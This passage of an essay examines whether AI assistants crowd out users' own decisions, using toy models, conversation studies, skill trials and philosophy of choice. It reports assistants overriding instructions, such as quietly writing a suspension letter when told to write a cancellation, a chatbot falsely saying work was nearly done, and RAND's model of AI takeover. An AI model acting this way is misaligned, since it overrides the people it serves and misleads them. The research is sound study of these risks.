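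We can't tell from her behaviour which preference is really hers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that when people repeatedly select the same thing, this may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. A log in which she delegates more each year would look the same whether she had discovered that she dislikes planning or the assistant had trained her out of planning.

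Holding the assistant to her original $d$ would keep it from gaining by changing her mind, but she may have good reasons to change her mind, such as having a baby and no free evenings. In simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), stronger anchoring to past preferences made the population worse off. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. That allows slow change, but someone has to decide how much she would have changed under the baseline.

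Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. One of their own proposals permits only behaviour that every version of the person would find at least as good as having the AI do nothing. For Bob, this rules out everything except doing nothing. It works better for the traveller, because it would let the assistant advise her but not take over. Planning alone is worth 71 points to her plus her $d$ at the time. Advice that raised her own plan to 75 and cut her effort to 1 would make that 74 plus $d$, which is better for every version of her. If the assistant books without asking, she gets 78, which is worse than planning alone for any version of her whose $d$ is above 7.

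### When groups lose control

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a set of group members who can settle a matter whatever the others want, and it is minimal if it needs every one of its members to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

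A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If an AI takes one seat, only four of the ten consist entirely of people. With two AIs only one does, and with three none do, so the two remaining people can't form a majority without an AI's vote. The first AI seat causes the largest drop, from ten all-human coalitions to four, even though people still hold four of the five votes.

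In their terms, the committee suffers both *disenfranchisement*, because people lose votes, and *AI enfranchisement*, because AIs gain them. The third way to lose control is *agenda control*, in which an AI shapes the options people see. Five people could keep all their votes and still choose only from a list an AI had drawn up. Counting seats would not reveal this problem, just as counting clicks would not reveal that the list of hotels was padded.

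The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. To tell whether people have lost control, one also has to know who is in the coalition, because a five-person committee that always requires unanimity meets the same condition. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state could be irreversible: the AIs would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

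These reasons support the fourth premise, but they are claims about institutions and don't follow from the mathematics of coalitions. Only the loss of skill easily applies to the traveller, who doesn't need her assistant's consent to cancel her subscription. The coalition model also leaves out how developers train an AI, so it can measure a loss of control but can't show that outcome satisfaction caused it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations regularly check whether they could still restore human decision-making. The traveller could do the same by occasionally planning a holiday herself.

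### Complaining or leaving

The most direct reply to the crowding-out argument is that people who dislike losing decisions will say so or switch to another product. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where something like this can work. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system can learn to avoid it if it is optimized over more than the next step. YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly for that reason. If taking over decisions drives users away, an assistant whose training covers months of use could learn to stop. *Neural steering vectors* gives some further grounds for optimism because it found that people can grow to like a more functional, less friendly AI over time.

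Clickbait, however, leaves people dissatisfied with what they get, whereas the traveller likes her holidays and may never connect a vague sense of loss with the assistant. Boudreaux says that losing agency could feel like "a convenience, a relief". Switching also becomes less attractive the longer she waits. A rival assistant that left the choice to her would have been worth 7 points more per holiday at the start, but after eight holidays it would at first be worth 1 point less. The reply is strongest for people who notice the loss early, mind it a great deal and have another assistant to switch to.

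### Assistants that teach

An assistant could also make people better at deciding. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants as products whose purpose is to influence the user. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, argues that agents designed for convenience can weaken strategic judgement. Agents that draw out people's assumptions and trade-offs may feel slower at first, he argues, but increase their users' agency over time. *Metacognitive Scaffolds* cites a study in which students who had to generate ideas before consulting an AI did no better immediately, but gained most on a later task without the AI.

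If the assistant explained its bookings well enough to halve the traveller's loss of practice, an assistant that counted $d$ would keep deciding after fifteen holidays instead of eight. If she learned more from the explanations than she lost, the gap would shrink. Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's work in a variant of their model and still found an outcome with total delegation, though the person's skill no longer falls to zero there. If learning from the AI is as strong as the decay from disuse, her skill stays at half the AI's level.

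Assistants can teach, but training on outcome satisfaction does little to reward it. Students who see no immediate benefit have no reason to give a higher rating, and measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't necessarily help. If the assistant will also book the traveller's next holiday, she gets a result worth 78 whether or not she has learned anything. Teaching her improves the assistant's score only if the objective counts her ability to decide, or if she will sometimes have to manage without the assistant.

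### Time for larger decisions

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) argues that handing routine work to AI frees time and attention for more complex or creative tasks. Boudreaux, despite his worries, says his agency has in some ways grown with AI, because he can now code apps and build simulations. He also tries to set out his own ideas before asking AI.

Not every delegated decision should count as a loss, because choosing takes effort. Suppose a traveller faces ten small choices about seats and luggage. Making each one herself is worth 1 point to her but takes 2 points of effort, and the assistant would choose equally well. Handing them all over leaves her 10 points better off, and she can put the effort she saved into deciding where to go. If we counted only the decisions she makes herself, we would record a steep fall and miss this improvement.

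But the benefit depends on the assistant leaving the larger decision to her. An assistant that ignores $d$ doesn't distinguish between a seat she hardly cares about and a destination she would love to choose. It decides for her whenever it expects a better result, so as it improves it will choose the destination too.

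## What usage data and trials show about crowding out

If assistants crowd out choice, people who use them for years should make fewer decisions for themselves than similar people who don't. The evidence so far is less direct. It comes from conversation records, experiments lasting from 15 minutes to several weeks, interviews with daily users, and tests of what assistants do when someone asks them to decide.

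### Decisions people hand to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm.

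Actions are the category closest to crowding out. For these, a language model graded how far the user had handed over to the assistant decisions that involve personal values, such as whether to leave a partner or what to write to them.

| Grade | What the user does |
|---|---|
| None | Keeps all significant decisions, and uses the assistant for low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | Asks for input, for example on whether to send a message now, but keeps the decision |
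| Moderate | Regularly hands over some significant decisions, often by asking what to do |
| Severe | Hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life |

The most common kind of severe potential, for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all conversations.

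Among people who handed over actions, the most common request was for a complete script. Some asked Claude 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic interest, and received exact wording, emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying. They usually accepted what they got.

In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users made remarks suggesting that they had acted against their values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues assume that a large chatbot has a hundred million conversations a day, which would mean 18,000 such cases daily. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the assistant.

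These rates are rough. The language model's grade was within one grade of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four grades. Very rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent.

A bigger problem is that potential disempowerment isn't the same thing as crowding out. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asks Claude what to do on a Tuesday decides less for herself than she did a year ago. Their grades leave out low-stakes decisions, so an assistant could choose a person's flights, dinners and birthday presents without causing any concern. The grades also don't depend on whether the person wanted to keep the decision. A man who can't face writing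 to his late wife's family, and gladly sends what Claude drafts, could get the same grade as someone who regrets it. (Sharma and colleagues say themselves that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily disempowering.)

### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked further back using 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

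The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the releases can't fully explain it, because the share climbed over several months and did not jump when the models came out. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within the six riskiest topics.

The people giving ratings may have changed too. As Claude made fewer coding mistakes, for instance, annoyed programmers would have had less reason to press thumbs-down, and personal conversations would have made up more of the ratings. Users also revealed more distress as the year went on, perhaps because they were more comfortable confiding in an AI. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to any single cause. Even a real rise wouldn't show that anyone had begun to decide less for themselves, because it could have come from new users who were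 always inclined to ask for direction.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

If people lose a skill by relying on an assistant, they may find it hard to go back to making the decisions that require it. Researchers can test part of this by giving some people an AI, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through a series of problems, alone or with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then everyone faced three more problems without help. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

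The second of Liu and colleagues' experiments, on fractions, is the most reliable. People who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. The gap was much larger in the first experiment, at 57 against 74 per cent, but the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying its answers, which probably lowered their group's average. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before anyone could use the AI. In the third, on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI scored 76 per cent and those who had worked alone scored 89 per cent.

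Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped problems. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, and the others skipped 11 per cent. For reading, the figures were 8 and 1 per cent. In the second experiment, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Skipping didn't reduce people's pay, which didn't depend on their answers, so people might persist longer when skipping has consequences.

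Other trials give mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI did worse on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. ScienceAlert reports an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who had been free to use ChatGPT on an assignment remembered less on a surprise test 45 days later. In a trial by Fan and colleagues, which appears in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

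One careful trial found a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision. Students with access to AI scored higher on a test that everyone took without it, and some of the gain remained a week later.

| Trial | People | Task | Unaided result afterwards, with AI against without |
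|---|---:|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | 305 | Fractions | 57% against 74% solved |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 585 | Fractions | 71% against 77% solved |
| Liu and colleagues, third | 168 | Reading | 76% against 89% solved |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | New code library | 17% lower |
| Barcaui | 120 | Assignment on AI | 5.75 against 6.85 out of 10, after 45 days |
| Fan and colleagues | 117 | Essay | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
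| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Unfamiliar topic and essay | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

The last result calls for some caution, because students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Students who had used AI also wrote better essays a week later without it.

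The trials may disagree partly because people used the AI in different ways. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final fraction problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Contractor and Reyes likewise found the largest gains among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more capable or motivated to begin with. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 37 people who had the AI but said they ignored it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had it. Since they reported not using the AI, their higher score probably reflects differences between the people rather than an effect of the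 AI.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a trial in which some participants received feedback on what their recent AI use meant for their own practice. Those participants relied on the AI less for answers and later scored close to people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked the AI for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Skill depended more on how much reasoning people still did themselves than on how often they asked. Both results suggest that AI harms learning when it replaces practice.

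Most of these trials, however, involved people who were still learning a skill. There is weaker evidence that people lose a skill they already have, such as a traveller who has planned holidays for twenty years. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the dispute about the best-known example, a study of colonoscopy. Experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the study covered only 19 doctors, their patients differed between the two periods, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

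MIT News describes a study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were genuine. They were 21 per cent more accurate with an AI, but by the fourth week they had become worse at judging new items without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the study had no group that went without AI for the whole month. Participants might therefore have declined anyway, for example because they were bored.

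Results about fractions also may not carry over to choosing a holiday. A test can measure whether someone has become worse at fractions, which have one right answer, but choosing between Lisbon and Norway depends on knowing what you like. These trials didn't test whether AI makes people worse at working that out or less willing to try. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on willingness. It found that people with more confidence in their own ability delegated less to an AI, even after accounting for how accurate they thought the AI was. People who notice their skill slipping might therefore delegate more, which would set off the spiral that Huang and Vishnoi modelled.

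People don't always take a decision back from an assistant, even when they could do so by not pressing "send". *When History Overrides Intent* reports an experiment with 360 participants in which the instruction was to write a cancellation letter. For some participants, the assistant wrote a suspension letter instead, because that fitted what it had inferred about the user from earlier exchanges. Of these participants, 75 per cent sent the suspension letter. Many may have come round to the assistant's view, but 11 of those who sent it still said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. An assistant that quietly changes a decision may therefore be harder to overrule than one that openly resists it.

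### Users who feel more capable

People who use AI every day often say it has given them more control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. They collected video diaries and interviewed people for about two hours at home or at work.

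Participants most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. A flight attendant credited it with helping her become a DJ. The father of an autistic boy felt he could now judge whether clinicians knew their job. These perceived gains mattered more to participants than the AI's mistakes. One business owner had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting, after repeated messages that the work was nearly done. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80.

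Many also worried about becoming dependent. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and thought, "You're getting dumb." But the participants didn't plan to change how they used AI.

The largest gains came from people with unpredictable lives and little support. One woman, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called the AI her "advisor" and her "big sister". She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If she had been talking to Claude, Sharma and colleagues might well have graded those conversations as moderate or severe, because she brought it decisions from so many parts of her life. But she sees them as the reason she took charge. We can't tell from her account whether she made up her own mind with the AI's help or did what it told her.

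Other participants came away less sure of themselves. One woman kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its version must be better than hers, then blamed herself for the wasted time. Beacock and colleagues found that people with little confidence in their own judgement were more likely to defer to the AI and to judge themselves by how well it performed.

These interviews are good evidence of why people keep using AI, but weaker evidence that it leaves them with more control. Beacock and colleagues recruited current daily users, so they missed anyone who had stopped because AI made them feel helpless. Google, which sells AI, funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Mitelut and colleagues predicted that people could lose control without feeling the loss. If so, users could feel capable whether they had gained control or lost it. Beacock and colleagues accept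 that some of the gains may be illusory, or may reduce what people can do later.

Still, many of AI's heaviest users report that it makes them better off, and anyone who claims that AI generally makes people worse off by deciding for them has to explain this. The clearest evidence of harm from handing over a decision comes from the few people who told Claude they regretted what they had sent.

### What assistants do when someone asks them to decide

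*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon and colleagues, tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. The revised version covers 25 models. It consists of 3,000 requests from simulated users, 500 for each of six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. OpenAI's o3 model scores the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

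For deferring important decisions, the average was 39.2 per cent. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

| Developer | Average | Highest-scoring model | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (74.2%) | Claude 3 Haiku (32.8%) |
| Google | 42.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (80.5%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (17.3%) |
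| Meta | 30.3% | Llama 4 Maverick (46.6%) | Llama 3 70B (17.5%) |
| OpenAI | 26.1% | o3 (48.8%) | GPT-4.1 mini (2.1%) |
| xAI | 17.8% | Grok 3 (21.4%) | Grok 4 (14.2%) |

The differences are too large to attribute to the judge. Three other language models ranked the first 20 assistants on this behaviour in almost the same order. In a separate check across all six behaviours, o3 agreed with the average of several human raters more closely than individual raters did. A high score isn't always good for the user, though, since some people would rather not make the decision.

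Better models don't reliably leave more decisions to the user. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within two days of each other in April 2025, yet GPT-4.1 scored 3.5 per cent and o3 scored 48.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower than Claude 3 Opus, which is a year and a half older. Most older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking them. An assistant can therefore become much better at finding out what a user wants without becoming more inclined to let her decide, as one would expect if it valued her input only as information.

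The newest models in these tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, and developers have since released several generations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6. It uses different tests, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show a trend, but the weakness seems to persist. In conversations that tested support for users' agency and sense of purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour 56.0 per cent of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 43.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 and 53.1 per cent across all topics.

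These conversations ran over several turns, and some failures appeared only late. In one, the simulated user was deciding whether to accept a job offer. The model first set out a balanced way to think about the decision, but when she pressed for a definite answer, it gave in and told her to turn the offer down. The simulated users applied this pressure deliberately, so MIT Media Lab warns against treating the scores as estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

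### Whether training is to blame

Sharma and colleagues also tested users' ratings and the reward model, two parts of the training process that are at fault according to the crowding-out argument.

Overall, users gave a thumbs up to 79.8 per cent of the conversations they rated. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. If people generally disliked handing over value-laden decisions, one would expect lower ratings.

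Part of this difference may come from timing. Approval of all conversations rose from about 76 to 84 per cent over the period, and conversations with potential for disempowerment also became more common, so more of them fall in the months when approval was higher overall. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards, timing alone would put their approval about one percentage point above the average. Timing also affects another finding. Conversations about relationships had more potential for disempowerment in months when the topic was more popular (correlation 0.83), but two things that both rise over a year will correlate even if they are unconnected.

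Sharma and colleagues offer two interpretations of the high ratings. People may approve in the moment of something that harms them later, which would make short-term ratings a poor guide for training. Or they may have a robust wish to defer. Cases where we know what happened afterward help to decide between these. Approval was above average when users had come to believe something false, so people can approve of an interaction when they haven't noticed that it harmed them. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret. Ratings collected before they acted would not have reflected that regret.

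Many more people hand over a decision and never mention regret, and for them a wish to defer is at least as plausible an explanation. They usually ask for direction explicitly, and some people in the lottery experiments would pay to avoid a choice. A simpler possibility is that they liked the message Claude wrote and hardly thought about who had decided what it should say.

The second test examined whether a reward model gave disempowering replies higher or lower scores than other replies. Anthropic had trained the model, which Sharma and colleagues call a preference model, to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which a simulated user invited the assistant to take over or to confirm a doubtful belief, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers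 used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples of them. A strong preference in either direction should have made disempowering replies more common or rarer among the picks as the samples grew, but their share changed little.

In one of the published examples, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells him to eat, take a ten-minute break and work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice, but adds that he knows his situation best and asks what sounds doable. The reward model gave the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. Under the usual comparison formula, that gap means about 73 per cent of people would prefer the first.

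Sharma and colleagues classify the first reply as disempowering. But this user had the right to decide and chose to give it up, and the second reply hands the decision back to him. An objective that included the intrinsic value of choosing might well favour the first reply too, since that value is probably negative for a tired and hungry man. The researchers picked such examples to show that the reward model favours disempowering replies, but in some of them the reply it favours does what the user asked.

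A reward model that gave no weight to who decides would behave in roughly this way, so the result fits an objective that leaves this out. It counts against the stronger suspicion that training actively teaches assistants to take over, at least for this reward model and the modest amount of selection in the test. Developers also train assistants on much besides ratings, including examples they generate from written principles, and the wide spread of scores on *HumanAgencyBench* suggests that such choices matter a great deal.

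None of these studies compared users of an assistant trained only on outcome satisfaction with users of one whose training also counted their wish to choose. User ratings and the reward model both seem to do little to stop an assistant from deciding for people who ask it to. It is still a prediction that training on these signals leads assistants to take over decisions people would rather keep, and that people then stop making such decisions.

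## Whether the value belongs in the objective, in a rule or in neither

Developers have to decide how an assistant should treat its user's decisions without waiting for proof of crowding out, because any assistant that can act already treats them in some way. They could add $d$, the intrinsic value of choosing, to the objective, forbid the assistant to make certain decisions however good its judgement, or do neither and train it on results. Disagreement over these options is partly about whether having a choice is good in itself.

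### A paradox about freedom of choice

Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice isn't valuable for its own sake. He compares *option sets*, which list the possible outcomes for a person in a situation, exactly one of which will happen. If the set has only one member, she has no choice. Suppose someone might buy insurance, skip it or get it free. If freedom of choice is good for its own sake, she should be better off facing {buy, skip} than {buy}, even if she would buy in both cases.

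Gustafsson thinks that anyone who believes in this value should accept five conditions:

1. If a rational person could prefer either of two options, having both offers better freedom of choice than having just one.
2. Adding options that every rational person would rank below one already in the set does not make the freedom of choice better.
3. Adding options never makes it worse.
4. No set with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another set with a single option, because neither offers any.
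5. If one set is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

Call the options $B$ (buy), $S$ (skip) and $F$ (free). Reasonable people disagree about whether insurance is worth its price, but everyone should prefer free insurance to both alternatives. By conditions 2 and 3, adding $B$ and $S$ to $F$ changes nothing. By condition 3, the full set is at least as good as $\{B, S\}$, which by condition 1 is better than $\{B\}$. So

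$$\{F\} \sim \{B, S, F\} \succeq \{B, S\} \succ \{B\},$$

where $\sim$ means "offers equally good freedom of choice". By condition 5, someone forced to take free insurance has better freedom of choice than someone forced to buy it. Condition 4 rules this out. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to.

A defender has to drop one of the conditions. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would drop the second. He sees agency as an ideal of making a difference to the world, and holds that someone who chooses one of ten options also rejects the other nine. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her cut her own salary to any lower amount. She has many more options, but it is hard to see what good they do her. On Hurka's view, padding a traveller's list with bad hotels would also count in an assistant's favour, since the traveller could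 reject them all.

Sen seems to reject the fourth condition. He argues that someone ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which she would have read anyway, is surely less unfree than someone ordered to read a film star's memoirs. Gustafsson answers that Sen is describing the freedom to lead the life one would choose, which is different from freedom of choice. In the holiday example, a perfect predictor that books Lisbon leaves the traveller free to lead the life she would choose but takes away her freedom of choice.

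I think the third condition is the best one to give up for somebody who values the act of deciding.

Deciding whether to pay for insurance takes judgement about risk and money, but an offer of free insurance leaves nothing to judge. Gustafsson objects that the free insurance might be only slightly better than whichever other option the chooser preferred. Adding a good option would then leave her worse off overall, because the tiny gain couldn't make up for the lost choice. That is odd, but how odd depends on how much choosing is worth. If it is worth a few per cent of the result, as the lottery experiments suggest, she could lose at most a few per cent.

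Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who published a similar paradox in 1982, think "the value of choice" covers both the range of preferences a set of options could satisfy and the scope the set gives for significant acts of choice. Gustafsson replies that the five conditions should hold for the two values combined, but this doesn't follow. Free insurance on its own arguably satisfies a wider range of preferences than bought insurance on its own, which breaks the fourth condition, and adding free insurance can reduce the scope for significant choice, which breaks the third. The two values combined could easily break both conditions.

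Even if Gustafsson is right, the paradox is no objection to $d$. It concerns whether freedom of choice is good for its own sake, whereas $d$ is what a particular person gains or loses by choosing when the result is the same. That includes pleasure, pride and relief, which Gustafsson could class as effects of choosing. The argument still gives developers a reason not to reward an assistant for leaving options open unless those options are useful to someone.

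Gerald Dworkin tried a shorter refutation in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). He argued that if choice had intrinsic value, someone could sensibly prefer choosing between her second and third favourites to receiving her favourite. Gustafsson finds nothing strange in that preference for a person who values choice. The traveller with a $d$ of 14 is such a person, since she does better with her own plan worth 70 than with the assistant's worth 78. Dworkin's other argument is a more serious objection to assistants that always ask. Once people can choose something, others can hold them responsible for it and press them to choose a certain way. The daughter who has to pick her father's operation takes on a responsibility she didn't have while the surgeon was deciding.

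### Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains why choice matters without ranking option sets. He describes three kinds of value. Choice has *predictive* value when a person's response is a good guide to what will please her, as when a diner orders from a menu. It has *demonstrative* value when the result is supposed to express something about the chooser, as when a man picks his wife's anniversary present himself so that it will show what he feels for her. It has *symbolic* value when adults normally decide a matter for themselves, so that taking the decision away from one of them marks her as incompetent.

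Developers have reason to treat these three kinds of value differently. Predictive value is instrumental, so the outcome gap already includes it, and it shrinks as the assistant learns what the diner likes. Demonstrative value doesn't shrink as predictions improve. An assistant that correctly predicted which necklace the husband would choose and ordered it would still spoil the present. But he may not care who picks the wrapping paper, so a term for demonstrative value in the objective would have to vary with the person and the choice. Symbolic value depends on how others treat a person, and asking her permission usually removes the insult of deciding for her. A rule against deciding uninvited would protect symbolic value without anyone having to measure it.

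### Putting a price on choice

An assistant may face hundreds of small conflicts between getting a better result and letting the user decide. If its objective includes a term for $d$, it can weigh the two in each case. The term can be large when the user is choosing a destination, close to zero when they are choosing a seat, and negative when they would pay to avoid the decision.

Giving the value a limited weight in the objective also fits how people behave. Neri and Rommeswinkel found that a dislike of interference best explained the bids of between 56 and 77 per cent of their participants, depending on the analysis. These participants put only a limited price on avoiding interference.

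The main objection is that a fixed $d$ stops protecting anyone once the assistant is good enough, as in the earlier case where a gap of 15 outweighed a $d$ of 14. A defender could reply that $d$ grows with the stakes, as it roughly did in Zurich. Let $S$ now stand for the stakes, meaning the difference between the best and worst results she might get, and suppose that $d$ is a share $k$ of them. If the outcome gap is a share $g$ of the stakes and choosing takes effort $e$, she should decide when

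$$k > g + \frac{e}{S}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.2, the gap is 16 per cent of the stakes and the effort is 2 points. With 50 points at stake, deciding and delegating are equally good for her. With 100 at stake, she gains 2 points by deciding, because everything except the effort has doubled. But if the assistant improves until the gap is 30 per cent of the stakes, it should decide for her no matter how much is at stake. The reply therefore addresses a worry about important decisions but not the worry about skilled assistants.

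A better reply is that advice narrows the gap, and keeps doing so as the assistant improves. If every plan the assistant lists is within 3 points of the best, the traveller loses at most 3 points by choosing from the list, however much better the assistant is at planning. This works less well when only one answer is right or when she keeps rejecting good advice. It also requires the assistant to be honest in what it lists.

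None of this will satisfy someone who thinks the decision is simply hers, because on that view the assistant is wrong to weigh the value of her choosing against other benefits at all.

### Decisions that belong to the person

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), distinguished treating rights as goals from treating them as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuing a goal. An assistant whose goal was to minimise violations of the traveller's decision rights might take one decision from her today to stop an airline's app from taking three tomorrow. A side constraint would forbid this. The assistant would look for the best result it could reach without taking a protected decision uninvited, however much better the outcome of taking one would be.

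*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to think and behave, says that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. These advantages are considerable here. For example, a traveller can see whether her assistant bought a ticket without asking, but she can't see whether it put her $d$ at 14 or at 4.

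In training, the difference between a rule and a term in the objective is less sharp. Developers can enforce a constraint with a penalty that rises whenever the model breaks the rule more often than they allow. Dai and colleagues trained a language model in roughly this way in 2023, with harmlessness as the constraint. Applied to decision rights, the penalty would act like a $d$ that rises as the assistant's advantage grows, which a fixed $d$ does not. A model trained this way can still occasionally break the rule, so for purchases it is more reliable to build the rule into the software around the model, so that no payment goes through unless the user approves it or has given permission in advance.

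If a rule makes the assistant ask about every seat and luggage tag, the traveller spends 2 points of effort on choices worth 1 point to her. The rule therefore needs a list of matters on which the assistant must ask, and any simple list will get some cases wrong. With a 200-euro threshold, for example, the assistant could pick a 190-euro flight to a funeral without asking, but would have to ask about a 210-euro office chair. A narrow rule may also teach a model more than was intended. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might come to care more about covering itself than about helping. Similarly, a model trained always to ask might learn to pass responsibility to the user.

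Emergencies are harder. Suppose an airline cancels the traveller's flight to her sister's wedding while she is asleep, and the only other flight that would get her there has one seat left. If the assistant waits until she wakes, the seat will be gone and she will have no decision left to make. In medicine, doctors may give an unconscious patient urgent treatment without her consent, but generally not if she validly refused it beforehand. This exception depends on whether the patient can decide in time, not on how much she would gain. The assistant could follow the same principle and buy the seat, preferably a refundable one, unless the traveller had told it not to. If she were awake and reachable, it would have to ask her first, even if the fare were a bargain.

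The rule should allow for people who want relief from deciding. If it required users to make their own important decisions, it would force the daughter to decide about her father's operation. The right to make a decision includes the authority to give it away, so the rule should forbid the assistant from making a protected decision uninvited, but allow it to accept one that the user hands over.

### Choosing not to choose

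Sunstein argues that people who leave a decision to somebody else are often exercising their freedom, as when a diner tells the waiter to bring whatever is good. He regards forcing such people to choose as a form of paternalism because it overrides what they want, although those who favour forcing them usually think they oppose paternalism. A standing delegation extends the idea to a whole class of decisions. A traveller who lets her assistant book any direct flight under 200 euros has made a choice that covers every such flight, and she keeps her authority over the next one if she can withdraw the permission.

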